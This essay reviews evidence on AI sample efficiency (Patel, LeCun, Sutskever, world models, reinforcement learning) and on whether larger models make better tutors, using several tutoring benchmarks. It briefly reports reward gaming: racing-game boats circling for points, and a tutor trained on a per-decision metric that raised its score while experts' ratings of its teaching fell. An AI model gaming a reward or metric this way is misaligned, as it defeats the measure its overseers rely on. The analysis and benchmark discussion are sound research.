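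Much of that ratio comes from unequal starting points. A 16-year-old has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. Waymo's 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours at the same speed. If the teenager's whole waking life counts as practice, the ratio falls to about 70. Waymo's total also grows with every trip it sells, so it includes more driving than Waymo needed to learn to drive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) also counts the teenager's earlier life and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude, but he includes Tesla's data as well as Waymo's.

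These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. Nobody has yet built a general learner that spends years on videos, games and books and then learns to drive in 20 hours.

Patel makes a similar comparison for language. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

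Evolution could explain why people need less experience than models if it had in effect pretrained the brain, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome would fit in 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely determined how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, with the learning itself happening during each person's lifetime.

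Ilya Sutskever says in Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that evolution may have given people a lot of help with driving, because our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. But evolution can't have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, and they still learn those from far fewer examples than models do. Sutskever concludes that people may simply be better learners. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone is more cautious. He told Transformer that people might be better only at learning what matters in the human world, which doesn't include predicting how a protein folds.

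A trained model can also learn quickly while doing a task. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as successful human players in ARC's games. The inefficiency is therefore mainly in training, where each new skill still takes a lot of work. Patel describes companies that hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

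### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that children learn from an enormous amount of data, but that most of it is not text. The calculation in LeCun's lecture slides (2024) goes like this:

1. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 57.6 million seconds.
2. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and each carries about 10 bytes a second. Together they carry 20 megabytes a second.
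3. The child has therefore taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
4. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, has taken in 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

LeCun has since changed both numbers. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the data a child has taken in and all the text on the internet each amount to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's new total implies about one byte per fibre per second. The Decoder's report on LeCun's debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown gives the new total alongside the old rate of 20 megabytes a second, but four years at that rate would produce ten times as much.

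The choice of unit matters more than a tenfold revision. Bytes measure the size of a signal, including any repetition, and much of what a child sees is the same living room as a moment ago. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is worth tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 2 bytes per token, LeCun's figure for the first four years alone is 50 trillion tokens, at least 50 times as much. Text is repetitive too, so discounting only the visual data would also be unfair.

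The estimate does show that counting only words understates the data available to a child. If LeCun is right about the quantity, people learn from at least as much data as models do, but of a different kind, and the remedy would be to train on video instead of making text models larger.

Patel reasonably replies that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. So are deaf people who communicate through signing and reading, though they take in well under 200 million tokens of language. So the volume of sight or sound can't be what makes people intelligent. But a blind child still touches things, moves around and finds out what happens, so the reply doesn't show that reading alone would be enough.

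### How much a larger model can save

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and Patel estimates that the largest models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would need as little experience as a person does.

The Chinchilla formula gives a limit to this saving. Infinitely many parameters would remove Chinchilla's size penalty of 0.083. Its data penalty could then rise from 0.163 to 0.246 without changing the loss, and that happens at about 320 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. The saving is a factor of a little over 4. For a model that starts with the formula's ideal balance of size and data, it is

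$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

which Patel rounds to 10. People are thousands of times more efficient than that. With only a person's 200 million tokens, the formula gives even an infinitely large model a loss of about 3.64. That corresponds to a perplexity of 38, compared with 6.9 for Chinchilla.

This is strong evidence that size alone won't make today's language models as sample-efficient as people in pretraining, but weaker evidence about learning in general. The formula comes from training runs on far more than 200 million tokens, and it describes how much text a model needs to reach a given loss. A larger model could need almost as much text as a smaller one and still be better at learning a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 was.

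### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever thinks that what a learner can do with data is more fundamental than how much data it has. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks that look like the public tests, which would explain why models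 score well on those tests but disappoint in practice.

Sutskever thinks models lack a good value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver notices a bad turn without an examiner. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until its answer is graded. Sutskever also mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks, which suggests that emotions provide part of this estimate in people. But he says models could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so adding one would not fix their poor generalisation.

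He believes there is a principle that would fix it and has ideas about what it is, but he declined to describe them, so this part of his case can't be assessed. The student comparison is an analogy, and the bug example dates from 2025. Models have since become far better at long programming tasks, but developers also gave them much more practice, so the improvement doesn't show that models now learn more from each example.

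### Learning after deployment

Sutskever also thinks the term AGI has misled people. If it means a finished mind that can already do every job, then a person isn't an AGI, because people know little and learn as they go. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*". Instead, human experts collect new data and retrain them. They argue that a larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because real life keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the data missed.

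A model with fixed parameters can still use new information if it is in the context, the text the model can see while it answers. This works well for a manual or a set of house rules. But the information has no effect once it leaves the context, and months of experience can be too much to fit. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a new employee takes in about 2 million words in six months of work. A model whose context holds a million tokens would have to drop or summarise more than half of that.

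Stored notes extend a model's context and can last for years. They helped Astra in ARC's games. But notes preserve only what the model wrote down, and some skills are hard to write down. AI researchers found this out in the 1970s, when they turned doctors' knowledge of infections into hundreds of if-then rules and lost whatever the doctors could not put into words.

Retraining, which Cursor already does with its code-completion model, changes the model's parameters, so it can build skill as well as store facts. Retraining separately for every user or office is harder. New training can damage old abilities, and if everyone shares one model, one customer's secrets could appear in another's answers. A company could keep a copy for each customer, but it would have to repeat the training for every copy whenever it released a better model.

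Smaller systems can already adapt while in use. Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues at New York University built a world model that corrects itself while it plans, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026). The model can adjust, for example, when an object weighs less than expected, but that is much simpler than learning a profession.

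Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* attributes companies' slow adoption of AI outside programming to this kind of limitation. The essay quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately, and so would a machine that learned as they do. By June 2026, Patel was giving more weight to the opposing view, because AI companies' growing revenue showed that training models for common tasks is very valuable, even if they learn nothing afterwards.

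### World models and joint-embedding prediction

LeCun wants to replace language models as the basis of AI. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University (described in the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*), he defined a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. Such a system could plan by trying actions in its model before taking them. He called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world, but GPT-6.2 Astra's partial success with a simulated robot later showed that this was too strong even for language models.

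Text prediction works because a model can give a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. It can't list every possible next frame of a video. If it predicts the pixels of a windy street, it has to guess the position of every leaf, and the best compromise between all the possibilities is a blur. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In a simple version, training reduces

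$$\left\lVert P\big(f(x), a\big) - f(y) \right\rVert^2$$

where x is the present scene, a is an action and y is the scene that follows. The encoder f turns a scene into a list of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. Because the error compares lists and not pixels, f can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car. Giving every scene the same list would also make the error zero, so training needs a further rule that keeps the lists different. To plan, the system runs several sequences of actions through P and picks the one that ends nearest to the list for its goal.

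A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move objects it had never seen before on command, Transformer reports. In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (2026). If the result holds up, it counts against judging models by size, though a better internal picture doesn't necessarily let a model do more.

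LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle. In September an AMI vice-president said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). In an interview with James Manyika, LeCun admits that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

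World models may also depend on scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. According to Transformer, a leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would take much more data. Useful video is scarce, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they do laundry.

### Learning from experience alone

David Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning until 2026. He studied under Richard Sutton, who objects that predicting text has no consequences. In April, Silver raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn by acting, without imitating people.

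The best evidence for this approach is AlphaZero, which Silver worked on in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, played against itself and then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program at the time. The same method worked for other board games. These results show that human examples are unnecessary in some subjects and can even limit a system.

AlphaZero played tens of millions of games, so it doesn't show sample efficiency. It could learn from that many because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and every game has a clear result. A system that ran a hospital would have neither advantage. Rewards are also easy to get wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, boats in a racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. Ineffable has no product yet, so AlphaZero remains a demonstration in games.

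Dupoux and colleagues would combine observation, which scales well but does not separate causes from coincidences, with action, which does separate them but takes a huge number of attempts. In a system called CURL, a network first learned to summarise the screen in Atari games, and a second learner that used those summaries played as well as one that received the exact state of the game. Their full design adds a controller that decides when to watch and when to act, as a toddler does with a new toy. They suggest finding its starting settings by a process like evolution, with many simulated lifetimes inside a slower outer search. This part is a proposal, and simulating so many lifetimes would take a great deal of compute.

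### Networks joined to symbols

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with symbolic procedures, which apply rules to explicit concepts. Cao thinks people reason with a graph of concepts that they keep revising. After training, a program can still add a concept to such a graph, but a language model's parameters stay fixed.

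The company says its system designed a 3D-printed sheet that is strong, flexible and light, based on the layered scales of a butterfly's wing. But scientists had published butterfly-inspired designs for decades, and when Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design. The two were not qualified to judge the designs, but the example gives little reason to think the graph was necessary.

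The Riemann proof, which Claude wrote in Lean, is a much more impressive combination of a network and symbols. The symbols were used to check the network's ideas, but Cao wants them to do more than that. The proof also suggests that developers of language models can adopt the useful parts of a rival approach without giving up their own.

### When inefficiency does no harm

Supporters of scaling can accept nearly everything critics say about sample efficiency and reply that it doesn't matter much. Patel himself argues that a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would be old before finishing, but a model can do it once and millions of copies can then use what it learned.

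Suppose training a model in some skill costs $50 million. If people use the skill a billion times, that adds 5 cents to each use. If only 1,000 people ever need it, the cost is $50,000 each, and teaching a person is cheaper. Scaling can therefore make up for inefficient learning much better in common tasks than in rare or local ones. Patel thinks many jobs contain a lot of rare or local tasks, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

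AI companies plan to deal with the remaining jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. These researchers could discover an efficient method without learning efficiently themselves. The problem also suits current models because a program can check whether a new method reaches the same score with less data. However, a method that works in small experiments may fail in large ones. If the plan worked, the strong claim would still be wrong as stated, since reaching general intelligence would have taken a new idea. But the difference would matter little in practice, because scaling would have produced that idea.

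### How long a missing idea might take

People often infer that if language models can't reach AGI, it must be far away. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the last breakthrough was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

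$$\frac{t}{a + t}$$

This reaches 50% when t equals a, and 25% when t is a third of a. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He expects a new idea to spread faster than transformers did, because companies already have the computers to scale it up.

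The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough you count from. Alexander's list begins with neural networks in the 1950s and multi-layer ones in 1967. If the missing idea is as basic as multi-layer networks, the rule gives a 25% chance of finding it within about 20 years and an even chance within 59. He thinks AGI will very likely keep neural networks and probably deep learning, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the rule. The rule also assumes that one idea is enough. Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and two would usually take longer than one.

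Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start from wherever language models stop improving and to progress at the same rate. That happened with reasoning models, which developers built on top of pretrained ones. Critics doubt it will happen with continual learning, because a system may have to learn that way from the start, rather than gain the ability after it has been trained to imitate. Silver's approach deliberately discards what language models have learned, and Cameron compares world models to GPT-2, which would put them years behind language models. Companies would already have plenty of computers for either approach, but they would still have to collect the video or build the simulations.

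## Are more capable models better teachers?

Teaching is a good test of whether general ability is enough, because today's models already have the subject knowledge in the school curriculum. Critics of scaling in education claim that gains on general tests of AI do not reliably bring gains in teaching. Their claim allows for some improvement, since tutors need to give correct answers and better models make fewer mistakes. But if the critics are right, a school can't infer from a higher score in mathematics or coding that a model has become better at finding out why a student is stuck, or at withholding an answer at the right time.

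### Whether to reveal a step

A recorded lesson in *TutorMoments* (2026), a test of AI tutors from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows how solving and teaching can conflict. A tutor asks a student what 4/4 means, and the student answers "Four fourths", which only reads the fraction aloud. The tutor can then tell the student that four fourths make one whole, or ask a question that leads the student to that answer, such as how much pizza you have if you cut one into four pieces and keep them all.

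The tutor in the recording gave the student a rule, that a number over the same number equals 1, and then asked for 2/2. The student answered "One?" and then got 3/3 and 4/4 right. This went well if the goal was correct answers, but a student can follow the rule just by noticing that the two numbers match, without knowing that the bottom number tells you how many equal parts make a whole. Asking about 5/4 would be a better check, because the rule doesn't apply and a student who understands the notation can work out that it is one whole and a quarter more.

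Whether the tutor should have revealed the rule depends on why the student was stuck. If nobody had explained what the bottom number means, more questions would only have been frustrating. If the student knew but had not made the connection, a question would have let the student make it. Someone who only has to solve the problem doesn't need to know why the student was stuck, because 4/4 equals 1 either way.

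Training mostly rewards models for solving problems. A program that checks answers gives full marks for a bare answer such as "1", and Ai2 points out that developers train models to be helpful, which usually means doing the hard part for the user. The habit of giving answers can therefore raise a model's score on a general test and make it a worse tutor.

### Riley's argument from cognitive science

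Benjamin Riley, who founded the education think tank Cognitive Resonance, thinks language models are unsuited to tutoring for two reasons. He gives one in *Generative AI in Education*, a 2024 essay in Education Next. Teachers need what psychologists call a theory of mind, because they have to work out roughly what each student is thinking to guess which misconception lies behind a mistake. Riley argues that a language model cannot do this because it only predicts words.

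Riley's example is a problem he worked through with Khanmigo, the chatbot of the education non-profit Khan Academy. A pen and a crayon cost $2.50 together, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If the pen costs P, then P + (P − 2) = 2.50, so 2P = 4.50 and the pen costs $2.25. Khanmigo kept hinting that his correct steps were wrong, and even asked him to reconsider whether 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, according to The 74's *Benjamin Riley*. He calls this anti-learning, because the tutor was correcting errors that the student had not made.

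This part of his case is outdated, because Khan Academy has since given Khanmigo a calculator and current models rarely fail at such algebra. His general point about prediction repeats the "wrong target" argument, and the Othello experiments showed that a predictor can represent things nobody described to it. We need tests to find out whether models represent a student's misconceptions well enough to teach, since we can't infer this from the definition of a language model.

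Riley's other reason is that learning takes effort. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who compares hard thinking to a workout and says people avoid it when they can. In Langreo's (2024) interview, *Don’t Buy the AI Hype, Learning Expert Warns*, Riley says that a chatbot automates thinking, so a student who relies on it thinks less and learns less. When the investor Marc Andreessen praised the prospect of an infinitely patient AI teacher, Riley replied in The 74 that students need a somewhat impatient one who pushes them. He worries most about students who already find school hard, since they have the most reason to let a chatbot do the work.

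This argument doesn't depend on any weakness in the model. The danger may grow as models improve, because a chatbot has to write well to do a student's essay. But the argument only counts against using models to do students' work, and a developer could build a tutor that refuses to do it. Riley accepts other uses, such as drafting lesson plans for a teacher to check and translating materials for students who are learning English. Riley and Bruno (2024) also grant in *Education Hazards of Generative AI* that models have promising uses in schools.

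### Can models recognise good teaching?

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can be better at tests without being better at judging teaching. It uses records from a study of about 350 American mathematics teachers in the fourth and fifth grades, whose students are mostly 9 to 11 years old. The records include lesson transcripts, trained experts' ratings of the lessons from video, and the students' test results. Very few other datasets combine all three, and almost no text of this kind is on the public web, so the models could not have learned the task from many examples.

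Hardy and Kim asked 16 models to rate transcript segments on seven aspects of teaching, using three versions of the prompt. One version gave basic instructions, another asked for step-by-step reasoning and the third added detail from the experts' scoring guide. One task was to rate from 1 to 3 how well the teacher dealt with students' errors. A high score meant the teacher got to the root of a misunderstanding instead of just correcting it. The main analysis covered four of the seven aspects: dealing with errors, managing behaviour, leading discussion and using mathematical language precisely.

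They compared the ratings with the experts' ratings and with each teacher's value-added score. To calculate value-added, researchers predict how much a class should improve over the year from the students' earlier results and circumstances, and then measure how far the class ended up above or below the prediction. Hardy and Kim measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at lessons two at a time. If we ignore ties, it is

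$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

where A is the number of pairs that the ratings and the learning gains put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four lessons make six pairs. If a model's ratings match the learning gains on two pairs and reverse them on four, tau is −0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ratings give about 0.

The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Each model tended to give a lesson similar marks for different aspects of teaching, as if the marks all reflected one overall judgment of the lesson. Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not match student learning more closely, and many matched it less closely. The relation between ratings and learning was often negative. For dealing with errors, the median tau was about −0.15, which means the ratings put roughly 57% of pairs in the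 wrong order. A correction for noise in the test data increased that imbalance. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary models built on the same base.

### Why combining models made it worse

People often combine several models, hoping their errors will cancel out. Hardy and Kim averaged the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that scored higher on a written test of teaching knowledge. In the ratings for dealing with errors, the median tau fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. Using only the cases where all the models agreed didn't help either, and for behaviour management it pushed tau below −0.2.

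Averaging reduces only the errors that models make independently. Suppose half of the variance in each model's ratings comes from a misleading habit they all share, such as preferring fluent talk, and half is the model's own noise. If the shared habit has a correlation of −0.3 with learning, a single model's ratings have a correlation of −0.21. Averaging three models cuts the noise variance to a third but leaves the habit unchanged, so the correlation becomes −0.26. An unweighted average would therefore also make the correlation more negative. The result shows that high scores on a test of teaching knowledge did not correct the ratings, but it does not show that the highest-scoring models were the worst judges.

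Hardy and Kim also analysed why the error was larger in some ratings than in others. The choice of model or prompt reliably explained only 15% of this variation. The model alone accounted for about 7% and the prompt alone for about 2%. They conclude that a school can't expect to fix the problem by choosing a better model or rewording the prompt, and that the pretraining all these models share is probably responsible for much of the error.

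Much of the variation outside the 15% came from particular models misjudging particular transcripts, which nobody could have predicted from the model or the prompt alone, so the other 85% is not all error that the models share. In a version of the analysis that tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, up to 56% of the variation involved the model or prompt in some way. The analysis also explains only differences in error, so a mistake that every model made to the same degree in every rating would raise the average error without appearing in any of these shares. I think the models' agreement with one another is better evidence of a shared bias than the 15%, but neither result isolates pretraining as the cause.

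### How far the classroom results reach

Value-added scores are noisy. Hardy and Kim compare them to a baseball pitcher's record, which is hard to predict from one year to the next and even harder from a few innings. A transcript segment likewise covers only minutes of a school year. Even the experts' ratings correlated only weakly with learning, with a tau of 0.12 for precise language, 0.07 for behaviour management and 0.02 for both discussion and dealing with errors. Where the models looked worst, the experts were hardly better than chance. The models still did worse, and a negative correlation is more worrying than none, but the gap between models and people is smaller than it appears from the −0.28 alone.

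The models also had no video, and the lessons all came from mathematics classes in two grades in four American school districts. Some of the 16 models were old by late 2026, and the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of size. Most importantly, the models rated other people's lessons rather than teaching, and a good tutor could be a poor judge of 30-student classrooms. The study is most relevant to schools that want AI to evaluate their teachers, or to developers that want one model to grade another's tutoring.

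In *Edustories*, Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of judgement in models of different sizes. They collected 1,492 accounts by Czech trainee teachers of difficult situations in class, and asked models to predict from the description whether the teacher's response had failed, worked for a while or worked in the long term. On a sample of 310 cases, five education experts were right between 57% and 64% of the time. The best model, Qwen-3-30B, was right 58% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than Llama-3.2-3B, although it is more than 20 times larger. About 45% of the accounts ended in long-term success, so predicting long-term success every time would do almost as well as the weakest model. Štefánik and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and the trainees themselves judged whether their responses had worked.

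### Solving and tutoring on the same test

Other tests have models act as tutors. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the same models solve problems and how well they teach. In the teaching test, each model wrote the next reply to a student who had made a mistake. A small scoring model, trained to tell better tutoring replies from worse ones, then compared this reply with a human teacher's. Hints and guiding questions score higher than giving the answer away. The table shows how often the model's reply scored higher than the teacher's, first with a simple prompt and then with one that listed good teaching habits.

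| Model | Problems solved | Reply preferred, simple prompt | Reply preferred, teaching prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 88% | 6% | 7% |

The Llama rows come closest to a test of scaling. From 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the share of problems the models solved rose from 60% to 91%, but their teaching score with the simple prompt did not improve. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics, solved problems well, but the scorer preferred almost none of its replies.

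LearnLM, which Google trained for education, had the highest solving score in the table and tied for the best teaching score with the simple prompt, so the relation between expertise and teaching seems looser than the trade-off Macina and colleagues describe. Size also helped with parts of teaching. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at finding the first wrong step in a student's solution and made better use of the teaching prompt.

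### Why the best scores stayed near 56%

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers six subjects at high-school level, including biology and calculus. Experts wrote 1,490 examples in which a model has to adapt an explanation to a confused student, assess a student's work or give a hint. More than half include a picture, often of handwritten work. Each example has its own list of criteria, and an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, checks whether the answer meets each one.

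Important criteria are worth 5 points, minor ones are worth 1, and serious mistakes subtract 5. Suppose the task is to give a hint about 4/4, with 5 points for addressing what the bottom number means, 1 point for an encouraging tone, and a 5-point penalty for revealing the answer. A hint that meets both criteria without revealing the answer scores 6 out of 6. A friendly, accurate explanation that ends with "so it equals 1" scores 1 out of 6, or 17%.

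Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 16 models in the original study, with 55.65%, and GPT-5 was just behind. Models were weakest at offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies. But these scores don't measure how good the models are in absolute terms, because Srinivasa and colleagues kept an example only if at least three of five leading models had scored below 50% on it, which made low initial scores inevitable.

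Changes over time are more informative. On the current leaderboard of Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, Meta's Muse Spark leads with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still third, ahead of its successors Gemini 3 Pro (53.67%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (52.99%), even though it was one of the five models used to select the hard examples, which should have put it at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 also scores slightly below GPT-5. General test scores rose quickly over the same months, so these results support the critics' claim.

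Results over a longer period give less support to the idea that more capable models are better teachers. GPT-4o scores only 36%, about 19 points below GPT-5, and Muse Spark is well ahead of everything before it. Scores have risen over a few years as models have become more capable, but unevenly, and a newer model sometimes scores lower than an older one from the same company. The leaderboard does not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the pattern may have changed.

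### Too much help

TutorBench usually penalises revealing an answer when the student asked for a hint. Ai2 wanted to test the harder decision of whether a student needs help at all. Experienced teachers read 462 transcripts of real mathematics tutoring and marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the student to think harder. In the test, a model takes over from the tutor at one of these moments and continues for five turns with a simulated student. Other models judge whether the tutoring model's choices matched what most of the teachers recommended.

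Ai2 tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When told only to tutor well, the models tended to help too much and seldom pushed students further. All of them improved when the prompt explained the choice between helping and holding back, but they still varied widely. They also relied on a few techniques, often asking the student to explain an answer. Human tutors used more techniques and were much more likely to let the student work alone.

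The human tutors pushed for harder thinking in only 18% of the moments that called for it, and every model did better than that with the fuller prompt. Ai2 warns against concluding that AI tutors are better than people, because the teachers had specifically looked for moments when the human tutor could have done better. This selection lowers the human tutors' scores, much as TutorBench's selection lowers the models' scores.

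### When a small model beats a large one

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 smaller models that a school could run on its own computers. The task was to help children aged about 11 to 14 program a virtual robot by dragging blocks together. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 79%, while Nemotron, with 120 billion, scored 73%. A 30-billion-parameter model specialised in writing code scored 52%. Scores for giving a hint instead of a solution ranged from 6% to 81%.

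Lane and Kageler suggest that a model's family and training predict tutoring quality better than its size does, but in two comparisons within the Gemma family, the larger model scored higher. The larger Gemma 4 model scored 89% and the smaller one 72%. For the older Gemma 3, the scores were 69% and 50%. In both pairs, the larger model was more accurate about how the blocks work and better at giving hints. These comparisons hold more of the training method fixed than a comparison of Qwen with Nemotron, so I would give them more weight in judging the effect of size. But the test has just 17 scenarios, and two pairs of models can't establish a trend.

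### Evidence that larger models teach better

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, report the clearest evidence against the critics. They compared 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 conversations. The replies came from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models, from the small Phi-3 to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Human annotators gave each reply up to 2 points each for recognising the mistake, showing where it was, giving guidance and making clear what to do next. They then compared each reply's total with the average for the same conversation, so that no tutor gained an advantage from easier cases.

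Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and the best scored close to the experts on average. Phi-3 scored about as low as the novices. The models tested are several generations old, so the best current ones might equal or exceed the experts on the same scale.

This is evidence that capability helps with teaching. Finding a student's mistake requires understanding the mathematics, and a model that can't find the mistake can't give useful guidance. But the four criteria leave out the decision in the 4/4 example. A reply that names the error, explains it fully and dictates the next step could get all 8 points and leave the student nothing to work out. The models also challenged students' answers and reasoning less than the experts did, and they wrote longer, more polite replies. Across all the tutors, replies that challenged the student tended to get higher ratings, and more polite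 replies tended to get lower ones.

The evidence on size is mixed, partly because the tests differ in what they count as teaching. Larger models tend to be better at finding and explaining mistakes. For holding back help, training and instructions seem to matter more than size, though the Gemma results are an exception.

### Why a high rating is not a learning outcome

All these tutoring tests score what the tutor writes, but a learning outcome is what the student can do later without help. In the 4/4 lesson, a rater could reasonably approve of the tutor's clear rule and the three correct answers that followed. Only a later question about 5/4 would show whether the student had learned anything about fractions. Simulated students can't replace real ones in such a test, because they may not get confused, bored or discouraged as children do.

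The judges can be unreliable too. When Lane and Kageler tried Phi-4, a small model, as a judge, it gave one tutor's replies between 91% and 96%, while a person gave them 61%.

Training a tutor to score well can even make it worse. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a metric that scored each of a tutor's decisions separately, by how well it suited the student's situation, then averaged the scores. Training on this metric raised the tutor's score from 0.05 to 0.42, but experts' ratings of its teaching fell from 4.46 to 3.03. If a hint scores best in a given situation, giving only hints earns the highest average, and the trained tutor did repeat a single kind of decision every time. The average ignores the order of decisions, which good tutoring depends on.

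In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) compared tutoring style with exam results. They classified 14,637 replies that models had given to 203 students in a university course on AI. More than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem outright. After accounting for earlier grades and how each student used the chatbot, they found that the amount of help in the replies added little to predictions of three later exam scores. Almost every student received a lot of help, so there was too little variation to conclude that the level of help is unimportant.

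*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research up to August 2026, concludes that AI tutoring can improve learning under some conditions, but that fluent dialogue and high ratings for teaching quality are not enough to show that a tutor does so. Finding out whether a particular tutor works requires trials with students.

### A scaling law for educational agents?

If the size of a model is a poor guide to its teaching, developers might get better results by improving what they build around it. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Educational AI Agents*, propose that an educational agent improves as its developers specify and equip it more fully, even if the underlying model stays the same. In simplified notation, their formula is

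$$C \propto f(r, a, s, t, e)$$

where C is the agent's capability, r is how clearly the developers define its role, a is how detailed its teaching aims are, s stands for its skill modules, t for the tools it can use, and e for what the software that runs it can do. A thin specification might just read "math tutor". A fuller one might describe a guide for middle-school mathematics who asks for the student's own approach first, moves from indirect hints to direct help, and treats errors as clues to a misconception. The team's platform, EduClaw, writes such a profile from a one-sentence request and starts the agent in under a minute.

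This is a reasonable idea about design, but it isn't yet a scaling law. The 2020 law for language models predicts a specific fall in loss for any increase in compute, which anyone with enough computing power can test. Wu and colleagues don't say what form f takes or how to measure C, so their formula makes no numerical prediction. As evidence, they report building more than 330 agents and 1,100 skill modules, but these counts measure their output. They also observed that agents with role descriptions of over 50 words behaved more consistently than those with descriptions of under 20, and that adding more than seven teaching aims brought little further benefit. They give no learning results and leave separate laws for tools and skills to future work.

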